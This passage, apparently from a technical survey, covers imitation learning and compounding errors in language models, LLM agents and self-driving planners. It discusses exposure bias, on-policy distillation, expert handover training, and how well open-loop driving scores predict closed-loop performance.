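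loss = −Σ log π̂(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The model learns to continue text that the expert wrote, but in deployment it continues its own text, so its early choices determine which states it reaches later. As long as the model only generates text, there is no dynamics shift, because adding a token has the same effect in training and deployment.

More actions can be correct when writing text than when driving. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that a maths question can have millions of correct solutions. Many differ only in wording, so a model that words its answer differently from the expert has a high 0-1 loss even though its answer may be just as good.

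Log loss can also favour the wrong policy when a question has many correct answers. Suppose there are 20 possible answers and the learner considers two rules for which are correct. Rule 1 accepts 11 answers and rule 2 accepts 10. They share only one, which the expert always gives. If each candidate policy picks evenly among the answers its rule accepts, the expert's answer has a probability of 1/11 under rule 1 and 1/10 under rule 2. Log loss therefore favours rule 2, however many demonstrations there are. If rule 1 is the true one, the model is right only 10% of the time. Joshi and colleagues prove that failures of this kind can occur at any sample size. The error comes from misspecification, and a model that could simply repeat the expert's answer would avoid it.

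### Exposure bias

A language model predicts each token from the text before it, called the *prefix*. *Exposure bias* is the mismatch between training, where the prefixes come from the expert, and use, where they come from the model. Ross and colleagues' handwriting test in 2011 had the same mismatch. In 2015, Bengio and colleagues proposed *scheduled sampling*, which puts some of the model's own tokens into the training prefixes. The target is still the next word of the original text, even where that word no longer fits the changed prefix. At about the same time, Ranzato and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on whole sequences that the models generated.

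*Perplexity*, a standard score for language models, is the exponential of the average log loss on held-out text, so it measures in-distribution loss. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reports that errors accumulated as generated text got longer, and that this accumulation had a correlation of only 0.40 with the average log loss.

Compressed models show a similar pattern. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) stored models with fewer than three bits per weight, then trained them to match the original model's predictions on a fixed collection of text. The compressed models kept a smaller share of the original model's score as the answers got longer.

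| Test | Typical length of the original model's answer | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions, with no text to write | none | 86% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 130 tokens | 56% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 130 tokens | 59% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 410 tokens | 27% |
| AMC23 (competition maths) | 3,200 tokens | 16% |

The tests with longer answers are also harder, so length may not explain the whole decline. But the way the answers failed suggests exposure bias. In one compressed model, 70% of the MATH-500 answers ended in a repeating loop, compared with 12% for the original. The two models' stopping rates were similar over the first few dozen tokens and then diverged.

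### The (1 − ε)^H argument

In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that models that write one token at a time are doomed because their errors accumulate. If each token is wrong with probability ε, a text of H tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − ε)^H. At an error rate of 1%, this probability is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, identify two assumptions behind the formula. Every step must have the same, independent chance of error, and the model must never correct a mistake. Under these assumptions, the longest task that a model completes with probability s has this many steps:

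H = ln s / ln(1 − ε)

For s = 50%, the formula gives 69 steps at an error rate of 1%, 693 at 0.1% and 6,931 at 0.01%. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible task about ten times longer. The formula describes the earlier task in which recovery is impossible, where errors are amplified but there is no floor.

The result changes if the model can repair its errors. Suppose it makes an error with probability 0.01 at each step while its work is correct, and repairs an existing error with probability 0.3 at each step. The chance that its work contains an error then levels off at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.3), or about 3%, however long the task is. If one error in 100 can't be repaired, the exponential formula applies again with an error rate of 0.0001, and the model avoids an unrepairable error in about 90% of 1,000-step tasks. The decay depends on how often the model makes errors that it never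 repairs. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which formalizes the argument for exponential decay, excludes repair by assuming that later tokens can't bring a text closer to the correct one.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object instead that most tokens hardly matter. They divide a text into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connections, and H − k ordinary ones, with a separate error rate for each group:

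P(correct) ≈ (1 − ε_key)^k · (1 − ε_other)^(H−k)

Arbuzov and colleagues cite an estimate that about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant context. If only those tokens could go wrong, each with a probability of 1%, a 1,000-token text would be correct about 40% of the time. But if the share stayed at 9% in longer texts, the probability of a correct text would still fall exponentially with length, only more slowly than if every token could go wrong. Their argument depends on the number of these tokens, k, growing more slowly than the text, which they present as a hypothesis. They acknowledge that nobody has measured all the model's quantities together on one benchmark.

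### Whether mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant error rate with a simple task. They gave the model a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even if the earlier total was wrong.

Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Once the task reached 15 turns, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, completed fewer than half of its runs without an error.

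To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as this share rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, so length alone was no longer a problem for them, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will tend to follow a history full of mistakes with another mistake.

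"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were an exception. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing old turns from the history helped ordinary models. These results came from models available in 2025, tested on an artificial task in which every step was easy.

A single old error can also persist without making new ones more likely. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small model process up to 400 records, with no thinking before its answers, and number each answer. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added ten to one number in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When each later message began with the last correct count, every run returned to the right number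 within two steps. As with the two-button machine, the model followed the rule correctly from a wrong starting point and needed information from outside its own text to recover.

In two other tests, accuracy fell faster than the constant-rate formula predicts, though neither test separates the effect of past errors from that of length. *LongProc* (2025) reports that the error rate per item was generally higher in longer outputs. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed. Its fitted error rate grows by a factor of 1.003 to 1.10 per step, so it doubles every 7 to 231 steps.

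### How often agents repair their errors

An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or clicking on a web page. Its state includes the results of these actions, which can reveal a mistake. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recordings of agents and found 1,403 errors. Without help, the agents corrected 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, typically within two or three steps. In the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9%.

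Repair at this rate slows exponential decay but doesn't stop it. If agents fixed 55% of errors and every other error were fatal, the effective error rate would be 0.45ε, and the longest feasible task would be 2.2 times as long. But some unrepaired errors were harmless, since agents completed 20.6% of the tasks in which they repaired none. They completed 18.0% of the tasks in which they repaired only some errors and 60.0% of those in which they repaired all of them. Task difficulty may explain part of this difference, because both repair and success are more likely on easier tasks.

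Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error that caused the failure typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample excludes successful runs, so it can't show how often agents do use such evidence. The results suggest that many failures happen even though the agents have the information they need to recover.

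### Handing a task from student to expert

Demonstrations from a strong agent may contain few examples of the situations a weaker one gets into. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured how the situations of expert and imitator differ in software repair. In this task, an agent searches a codebase for a bug, edits files, runs tests and submits a fix, taking up to 80 turns per episode. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the imitators, called *students*, were models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters already trained on its demonstrations by behaviour cloning.

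Each model produced 50 rollouts across ten problems. Another network converted the history up to each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers. Lauffer and colleagues calculated the *Fréchet distance* between the student's histories and the expert's, which grows as the averages or spreads of the two groups diverge. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and rose more slowly after that. The distance between random subsets of the expert's own histories stayed very low.

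These measurements show that covariate shift grows over an episode, but they don't show how much harm it does. A student that searches files in an unusual but sensible order also moves away from the expert's histories.

To collect demonstrations in the student's states, Lauffer and colleagues let the student begin each episode and handed it to the expert partway through:

1. The program picks a turn at random from the first 30.
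2. The student works on the bug until that turn.
3. The expert takes over, with no sign that another model did the earlier work, and finishes the task.
4. The program keeps the episode only if the fix passes all the tests and the agent did not get stuck repeating itself.
5. The student trains on the expert's turns. Its own turns remain in the history, but the loss ignores them.

In one episode, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found and fixed it. Unlike DAgger, which collects one expert action at a time, this method produces finished episodes that tests can grade. It lacks DAgger's guarantee because the expert's actions determine the states after the handover.

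The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The 7B model solved 14% more problems with the method than with plain imitation, and the 32B model solved 13% more. The table shows results for the 32B model.

| Training episodes for the 32B student | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert episodes | 36.0% |
| 961 handover and 961 full expert episodes | 39.0% |
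| 961 handover and 2,000 full expert episodes | 40.0% |

The second and fourth rows use almost the same number of episodes, so the difference of four percentage points comes from the kind of data. With 500 problems, each score has a sampling error of about two points, which makes the size of the gain uncertain. Adding full expert episodes also helped, so plain imitation was still improving with more data. A mixture of the two kinds of data worked best.

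The timing of the handover made little difference. In a smaller test, students solved 31.0% of the problems when the expert took over in turns 0 to 6, 32.4% in turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% in turns 16 to 30. We would expect this order if later handovers covered more of the student's mistakes, but the differences are too small to be sure.

### Training on the student's own successes

Training on episodes that the student completed alone improved the 7B model little or not at all and severely reduced the 32B model's performance. This happened even though every episode had passed the tests and the program had removed the repetitive ones.

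Including the student's turns from handover episodes in the loss also hurt the 32B model, which then solved only 31.8% of the problems and lost nearly all of the gain. Including them made no difference for the 7B model. A passing test shows that the final fix works, but the episode may still contain pointless searches and wrong guesses, which behaviour cloning also copies. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with noisy demonstrations, the imitator did badly when it learned the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones.

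Repetition caused much of the damage in the smaller model. Some students solved easy problems despite reading the same files over and over. Such episodes made up 8.5% of the 7B training data, but leaving them in reduced the score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark of the same kind, from 17% to 11%. A student with no further training scored 13.3%. Adding more successful episodes can make an imitator worse if nobody checks the steps within them.

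### On-policy distillation

The handover method gives the student new examples to copy. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and a stronger model, the *teacher*, scores every token. As in DAgger, the feedback applies to states that the learner itself reaches. The loss is:

loss = E[Σ KL(π̂(· | sₜ) ‖ π*(· | sₜ))]

where the average is over text the student has written, sₜ is the prompt plus the first t − 1 tokens, and π* is now the teacher. The *KL divergence* at one step is:

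KL(π̂ ‖ π*) = Σ π̂(a | s) · log[π̂(a | s) / π*(a | s)]

with the sum running over all possible next tokens a. It is zero when the student and the teacher give the same probabilities, and large when the student favours tokens that the teacher considers unlikely.

Suppose a student working on a maths problem has written "To find the total, we". It gives "add" a probability of 0.6 and "multiply" 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss at this step is:

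0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.1) + 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.9) = 1.08 − 0.32 = 0.75

A version that uses less compute scores only the token the student wrote. *What Shared Prefixes Hide* (2026) describes the signal as the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus that of the student's. This gives log(0.1 / 0.6) = −1.79 for "add" and log(0.9 / 0.4) = 0.81 for "multiply", so training makes "add" less likely and "multiply" more likely.

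If the student mistakenly writes "add", the teacher scores the next token in a text that contains the mistake. If the student then writes "wait" and the teacher gives that word a higher probability than the student did, training will make this kind of correction more common, even if the demonstrations never included one.

Chen and colleagues used on-policy distillation on their compressed models. In the model that often got stuck in loops, the share of MATH-500 answers ending in a loop fell from 70% to 17%, and accuracy rose from 10.4% to 24.2%, close to the uncompressed model's 27.2%. Further training on fixed text for the same number of steps helped much less, so the earlier training had not simply been too short. However, the on-policy stage also rewarded correct answers, so the teacher's scores may not explain all of the improvement.

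To save computation, many implementations compare the student and teacher only on the teacher's k most likely tokens, which limits what the student can learn. *O2PD* (Zu, Zhao et al., 2026) shows that this loss hardly raises the probability of a good token that the student almost never generates. Among positions where the two models shared fewer than 30% of their most likely tokens, 87% were still below 30% after training.

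### Where the teacher's scores help

The start of the text matters most for training. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares student models trained on different parts of their own answers. Training on the first 30% of the tokens worked about as well as training on all of them, while training on the last 30% gave almost no benefit.

One reason is that early tokens affect everything after them. Zu and colleagues trained a student on only the first 20% of each answer and found that the student also agreed more with the teacher in the remaining 80%. The two models disagreed most near the start, so there was also more to correct there.

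The teacher may also become less reliable later in the text, because the student's mistakes are unfamiliar to it. Zu and colleagues tested this on MATH-500, where the student alone answered 73.8% of questions correctly and the teacher 85.8%. The teacher's final answers were less accurate when the student had written more of the solution before the teacher took over. In the reverse test, the student did better when the teacher had written more.

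Part of this decline is unavoidable, because once the student has written a wrong final answer, the teacher can't change the result without starting again. A low final score also doesn't prove that the teacher's next token is a bad choice, since it may still be the best one available at that point.

The content of the student's text seems to matter more than its length. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the teacher's accuracy fell markedly with longer prefixes when the student's original attempt was wrong, but not when it was correct. It therefore proposes training on the whole text when the student succeeds and only on the first part when it fails.

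Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, compared the teacher's token predictions after student text with its predictions after its own text. The two differed more as the prefix grew. The teacher mostly gave the student's tokens low probabilities, which discouraged them without making a better choice more likely. Wang, Yan and colleagues call this *reversed exposure bias* because the teacher now has to continue unfamiliar text. If the teacher's scores are consistently wrong in such states, they act like the labelling errors in DAgger, and more student text will not remove the resulting loss.

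Their remedy is to have the teacher write a correct continuation from a point before the student's text went wrong. The program then attaches this continuation after the student's faulty passage, with a transition between them. The student can then learn to recover, while the teacher never has to continue the faulty text. This improved average results on reasoning tasks by about 3%. The corrections that people record for robots in *RaC* follow a similar pattern.

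Another option is to train the teacher before distillation. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the teacher to reach correct solutions from the student's prefixes, then freezes it and begins distillation. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) notes that later tokens can still provide valuable supervision, and tries a schedule that starts with short texts and gradually lengthens them.

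### How long demonstrations for agents should be

Position also matters when the student learns from an expert's finished episodes. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, studied agents that type commands into a computer terminal. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's completed episodes, keeping only the first 4,000 to 16,000 or so tokens of each. Each trained model made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of problems for such agents.

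| Tokens kept | Training time | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved at least six times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 10 hours | 78 | 24 | 4 |
| 8K | 22 hours | 97 | 25 | 8 |
| 12K | 35 hours | 111 | 29 | 9 |
| 16K | 51 hours | 110 | 26 | 9 |

Longer demonstrations helped up to 12K tokens. With a 4K limit, the agents tended to stop too early. They ran into the problem, recovered and went on to succeed in 61 attempts at 4K and 82 at 12K, probably because the later parts of an episode show the expert checking its work and dealing with failed commands. Extending the limit to 16K added only one such recovery. Successful attempts also took 12.7 rounds of interaction instead of 10.8, because the agents more often carried on when they could have stopped.

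Dang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Cutting demonstrations short leaves the student without guidance for later states, and more episodes cut at the same point would not provide it. But later histories vary more, so a fixed number of episodes gives a less accurate estimate of the right action in each. More full-length episodes could make these estimates more accurate.

Selecting among the later parts gave better results. The model first trained on short openings, then only on the continuations it already gave a high probability. At 16K, this raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126. Using half of the long episodes still gave 122 and took 23% less training time than using all of them.

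## Driving models scored on recorded drives and on their own driving

Developers can test the same driving model in two ways. In an *open-loop* test, the model receives images from a human expert's recorded drive and plans where the car should go over the next few seconds. A program scores the plan, but the car never follows it, so the next image still comes from the recording. In a *closed-loop* test, a simulator moves the car along the plan and renders the next image from wherever the car ends up. Open-loop tests therefore measure the model on the states the expert reached, while closed-loop tests measure it on the states it reaches itself. Developers have many recorded drives, and recent simulators can rebuild the recorded streets in three dimensions, so both tests can use scenes from real roads.

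### How the scores work

The traditional open-loop score is *displacement error*, the average distance between the planned positions and those the human driver reached. A model can score well on it without any view of the road. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a small network that matched the best displacement errors of its time using only the car's own speed and acceleration.

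NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, checks whether a plan would have been safe. It takes one recorded frame, asks for a four-second plan, and moves a simulated car along it while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The score for that frame is:

score = NC × DAC × (5 · TTC + 2 · C + 5 · EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids causing a collision, and DAC whether it stays on the drivable area. TTC measures its safety margin in time, C its comfort and EP its progress, with weights of 5, 2 and 5. A safe, comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or 0.92, but it scores zero if it leaves the drivable area. A second version of NAVSIM adds more rules and some views from near the driver's later position, but the model's plan still doesn't determine its next input.

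Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where other cars react to the model's driving. The score for a route is the share completed, multiplied by a factor for each mistake, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for driving too slowly. A car that finishes the route but makes each of these mistakes once scores 42%.

NVIDIA's AlpaSim tests a driving model in 20-second scenes rebuilt from real recordings, and the model replans ten times a second. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least four metres from the route corridor. Otherwise the score depends on progress, with full marks for covering 80% of the distance the human driver covered.

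### Copying the last action

A model can do well in an open-loop test by repeating the last action, which researchers call the *copycat problem*. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that can see the dashboard reaches a low training loss by braking whenever the light is on, but when it drives, it brakes only if it is already braking. A model with the dashboard hidden has less information, but it drives better because it has to look for pedestrians.

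They tested the idea on a hill-climbing car, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. Some imitators received the previous action as an extra input, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. Others received random noise in its place, or the original game image without the number. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, and all the imitators reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations.

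Imitators that did not see the previous action approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or did not match them at any number tested. In Pong, the imitator that saw the previous action had lower validation loss but earned less reward.

De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A model that received the car's past positions had a lower validation error than one that did not (0.83 against 0.99), but it needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied widely.

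### Causal confusion or covariate shift

De Haan and colleagues attribute these failures to *causal confusion*, in which the imitator mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. The previous situation affects both the brake light and the driver's next action, so the two are correlated in the demonstrations. That correlation changes once the imitator's own actions control the light.

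They propose finding out which inputs the expert actually uses. With 30 inputs there are over a billion possible subsets, so they train a single network to act on any subset by hiding random inputs during training. They then run the network with different subsets and keep the subset that earns the most reward. If an expert is available, they instead ask the expert for the right action in states where the network's actions differ most between subsets. They report that this takes orders of magnitude fewer expert queries than DAgger.

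Spencer and colleagues reply, as mentioned earlier, that the policy's own actions cause a covariate shift and that nothing was hidden from the learner. In causal inference, a state s and an action a are free of confounding if:

P(a | do(s)) = P(a | s)

where do(s) means that an experimenter sets the state to s instead of waiting for it to occur. If the state includes everything the expert reacts to, the expert acts the same way however that state came about, and the two sides are equal. On this view, the imitator's few errors are concentrated in states that are rare in the demonstrations but that its own mistakes make common.

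They divide imitation problems into three regimes, assuming unlimited demonstrations. As before, u is the recoverability constant, and C is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the imitator visits a state to how often the expert does.

| Regime | Can a candidate policy match the expert? | Does the expert visit every state the imitator reaches? | Limit on behaviour cloning's loss | What the learner needs |
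|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Falls to zero with ε | More data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, so C is finite | The smaller of HCuε and H²ε | A simulator |
| Hard | No | No | H²ε | An expert to ask |

With enough data, error can approach zero in the easy regime, but some error always remains in the Goldilocks and hard regimes. Those two differ in how much the horizon can amplify the remaining error. For a drive of 1,200 steps with ε = 0.0001, u = 2 and C = 20, the amplified error is at most 4.8 steps in the Goldilocks regime and 144 in the hard one.

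For the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE, which runs the imitator in a simulator to see which states the imitator reaches, gives more weight to demonstrations from similar states, and retrains. Each new policy reaches slightly different states, so the process repeats. In one version the loss is at most Hu(ε + γ), where ε is now the error on the reweighted demonstrations and γ is the error in the estimated weights. With perfect weights and the same figures as above, the bound is 0.24 steps.

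Spencer and colleagues could not demonstrate the benefit on standard tasks because plain behaviour cloning left little room for improvement. With 25 demonstrations, it scored 5,349 in Walker2d, against the expert's 5,496, and slightly beat the expert in HalfCheetah. They also repeated experiments in which other researchers, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported weak results for behaviour cloning. With stronger optimization and different models, behaviour cloning performed reasonably well. They conclude that these benchmarks are so easy that they don't reproduce the failures engineers see in real driving.

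### How to tell the two explanations apart

The disagreement matters when deciding whether to collect more data. If the model can observe everything the driver reacts to, recordings in which the right action differs from the last action should stop the model from copying the last action. For example, a driver might brake for a shadow and release the pedal at once. But if the driver reacts to a pedestrian the camera cannot see, the last action contains information about the pedestrian, and the model will keep relying on it no matter how many recordings are added.

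An experiment could therefore add recordings of such disagreements without changing the inputs, then add the missing input without changing the recordings. The tasks in which de Haan and colleagues closed the gap with more demonstrations fit the covariate-shift explanation. The tasks in which the gap remained are inconclusive, because ordinary demonstrations may contain very few disagreements. Switching the brake light on by hand and watching the expert would not help either, since the expert would be expected to ignore the light under both explanations.

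The benchmark in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) tests copying differently, by changing where the car has to go. It starts with 3,888 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the robotaxi company. It keeps the first second of each drive and uses the lane map to find other places the car could reach by turning, changing lanes or going straight, which increases the number of tests to about 9,100. A planner that just continues the car's past movement would often miss the new goals.

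Their imitation planner predicts six possible paths and normally follows the most probable one. It completed 51.0% of the original scenes but 20.6% of the larger set. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because the most probable path does not depend on the goal. When the planner followed whichever path ended nearest to the goal, it completed 30.8% of the larger set. Some of the remaining drop may come from new goals that require harder manoeuvres, so it does not measure copying alone.

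Adding reinforcement learning raised completion to 49.6%, mostly by helping cars that had previously got stuck. But collisions also rose, from 15.6% to 22.3% of runs, and departures from the road rose from 8.9% to 26.8%. The planner's difficulty with new goals is consistent with both explanations, since the test varies neither the inputs nor the training data.

### Which open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving

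Developers want to know whether an open-loop score, which is easier to obtain, can replace a closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues collected published results for eight methods that had complete scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, and calculated rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 when two scores put the methods in the same order and close to zero when the orders are unrelated.

| NAVSIM score | Rank correlation with Bench2Drive |
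|---|---|
| Aggregate | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Avoiding collisions | 0.45 |

Displacement error was a much worse predictor of the closed-loop score, with a correlation of −0.36 across seven methods. A negative correlation is expected, since lower error is better, but one this weak could easily arise by chance with so few methods.

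All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which left little difference to rank them by, so the low figure for that measure does not mean that avoiding collisions is unimportant. SafeDrive had the best scores for collisions, time to collision and staying on the drivable area, but came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues suggest that cautious driving may explain this, though they did not test it. Driving slightly slowly for four seconds lowers a car's NAVSIM score only a little, but a car that does so over a whole route may miss a green light, wait through the red one and run out of time.

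A correlation of 0.90 suggests that the best open-loop scores can rank designs fairly well. But with only eight methods, one or two unusual results could change the correlation considerably, and a single model's closed-loop score can vary by about five points between runs. A method's two scores may also come from different networks or training data, so the study does not strictly test the same trained model both ways. Even scores that rank designs well are a poor guide to the size of the closed-loop loss. The highest and lowest scores were ten points apart on NAVSIM and 43 on Bench2Drive.

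Wang and colleagues also cite a 2025 technical report from Waymo on models that share one architecture. As training grew, closed-loop failures followed a curve of this form:

failure rate = a · C^b + K

Here C is the amount of computation used in training (not the ratio in the table of regimes), and b is negative. K is a floor, the failure rate found by extrapolating the curve to unlimited training. The formula alone does not show whether this floor comes from missing states, hidden information or the limits of the architecture.

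### The Lao Siji experiments

The ranking no longer holds when models trained on recorded drives have to drive in a simulator that is new to them. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several published models on 433 scenes in the AlpaSim simulator. Only py123d_garage and their own policy, also called Lao Siji, had trained in AlpaSim, on other scenes.

| Model | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim score | Scenes scoring zero |
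|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 217 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 245 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 299 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 63 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 35 |
| openpilot, as shipped | 82.0 | 0.377 | 247 |

DrivoR had the best open-loop score but failed half the scenes in simulation. Feedback from its own errors may explain only part of these failures, because it also hadn't been trained on the simulator's images. Gao and colleagues caution that the scores of models without AlpaSim training reflect the change of setting as much as the planner's quality.

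Their experiments on a single model provide better evidence. They started from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps the car in its lane and follows the vehicle ahead but cannot turn at junctions. They froze the part that processes images, added inputs for the route and the car's recent motion, and retrained 5% of the weights. The figures below are for openpilot at each stage.

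| Training | AlpaSim score | Scenes scoring zero | Left the road or route | Front collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As shipped | 0.377 | 247 | 132 | 38 |
| After training on human drives | 0.766 | 91 | 56 | 15 |
| After adding corrections on its own states | 0.907 | 35 | 16 | 15 |

The first stage used recorded human drives, including 70,000 frames altered to place the car up to a metre off its line, similar to ALVINN's shifted images. Some of the improvement must come from the new inputs, since the shipped model could not receive a route.

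The second stage followed DAgger. The policy drove in separate training scenes. Wherever the car went, a program with access to the map calculated a smooth path back to the human driver's line. The path had to return the car within two to three seconds without turning too sharply. Five rounds of corrections raised the score by 0.142, with most of the gain in the first two.

When Gao and colleagues left these corrections out of the final training, the score fell by 0.117 and the failures again resembled those of the policy trained only on human drives. In an earlier version without the map program, they raised the score by 0.111 by penalizing plans that came too close to obstacles or the road edge in the model's own states. Most of this gain disappeared when they kept those states but switched off the penalty, so the states alone were not enough.

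More training on the human drives did not have the same effect. A longer run achieved the best displacement error among the related variants, but its closed-loop score did not measurably change. Four variants added scenes with at-fault failures, ranging from 3 to 18, and the longer run added the most. This comparison used an earlier version of the policy and few repeated runs, so the evidence that longer training did harm is weak. It does show that the open-loop score can improve without a visible benefit in closed loop. Because the longer run made more passes through the same recordings, it doesn't show how training on a larger collection would have affected the results.

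A separate set of rules controls the car's speed and accounts for part of the final score. Without the rule that limits speed behind another car, front collisions rose from 15 scenes to 76. The corrections also helped without the rules, raising the score from 0.466 to 0.785 when the simulator followed the model's plan directly. The corrections taught the car where to steer but not to slow down, which fits the unchanged number of front collisions in the table.

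### Why good models fail simple turns

Turns accounted for much of the improvement in those experiments, and the same research group examined them separately in *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026). They selected 269 ordinary turns of about 90 degrees from the simulators AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey. On NAVSIM's recorded frames, four leading models planned 86% to 95% of turns successfully. In closed loop, the same models passed 9% to 68% of turns under a more lenient rule, depending on the model and simulator. Replays of the recorded human drives passed 88% to 100%.

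Scoring on recorded frames makes turning look easier than it is. In about half of NAVSIM's turn samples, the car is already turning when the plan begins, so the model only has to continue the turn. At the start of a turn, even a plan that goes straight rarely leaves the road within four seconds.

Gao and colleagues came close to comparing the two averages directly by measuring how often a point two seconds ahead on the plan lay outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path. For py123d_garage inside junctions, this happened in 2% to 3% of frames when the car was in the human's recorded positions and in 12% when the model drove. Some of the increase would occur even with sensible plans, because a car that has already drifted may need more than two seconds to return to the corridor.

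To find where the failures begin, they started each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different positions, speeds and headings. For most of the models, between 23% and 41% of turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others. Ten metres before the junction, the successful and unsuccessful drives usually looked alike. They diverged inside the junction, as the failing car's heading drifted away from the human driver's.

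Gao and colleagues then changed the heading deliberately, rotating the car by four degrees at the entrance to a junction. Among turns that each policy had previously passed, this caused failures in 3 of 17 for py123d_garage, 5 of 27 for their own policy and 14 of 44 for WA-JEPA. Moving the car sideways by five centimetres caused only one failure in 176 runs. For turns that had failed, they rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than two degrees. This fixed about half of the turns, while rotating the plans by the same amounts in random directions fixed almost none.

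These results are direct evidence that a model's own driving amplifies its errors, though they cover only a few models and a few dozen turns for each. The effect depends on the road. WA-JEPA, DrivoR, py123d_garage and the group's own policy passed 33% to 56% of turns on Odyssey but completed 87% to 91% of equally long straight stretches, because they usually corrected their drift on the straight stretches.

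### Corrections the model needs and corrections someone guessed

The group again used the retrained openpilot as its policy. The policy's success rate on AlpaSim turns rose from 19% as shipped to 51% after training on human drives, and to 76% after adding corrections for states it had reached itself. Removing those corrections lowered its score by 9 to 15 percentage points in each of the three simulators, including the two in which it had never trained.

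Because small errors at junctions caused the remaining failures, Gao and colleagues pushed the car off its line at junctions and trained the policy on steering back to it. The policy then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a policy trained equally long without the new data. But it passed no more turns when driving by itself in any simulator, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 percentage points lower.

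The cause seems to be that the retrained policy had learned to recover by following the route it received as an input, and Odyssey's routes can lie metres outside the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the original policy drove cleanly, the retrained one managed two with the supplied route and 11 with an accurate one. The new recordings covered the right positions, but this was not enough because they allowed more than one rule for recovering.

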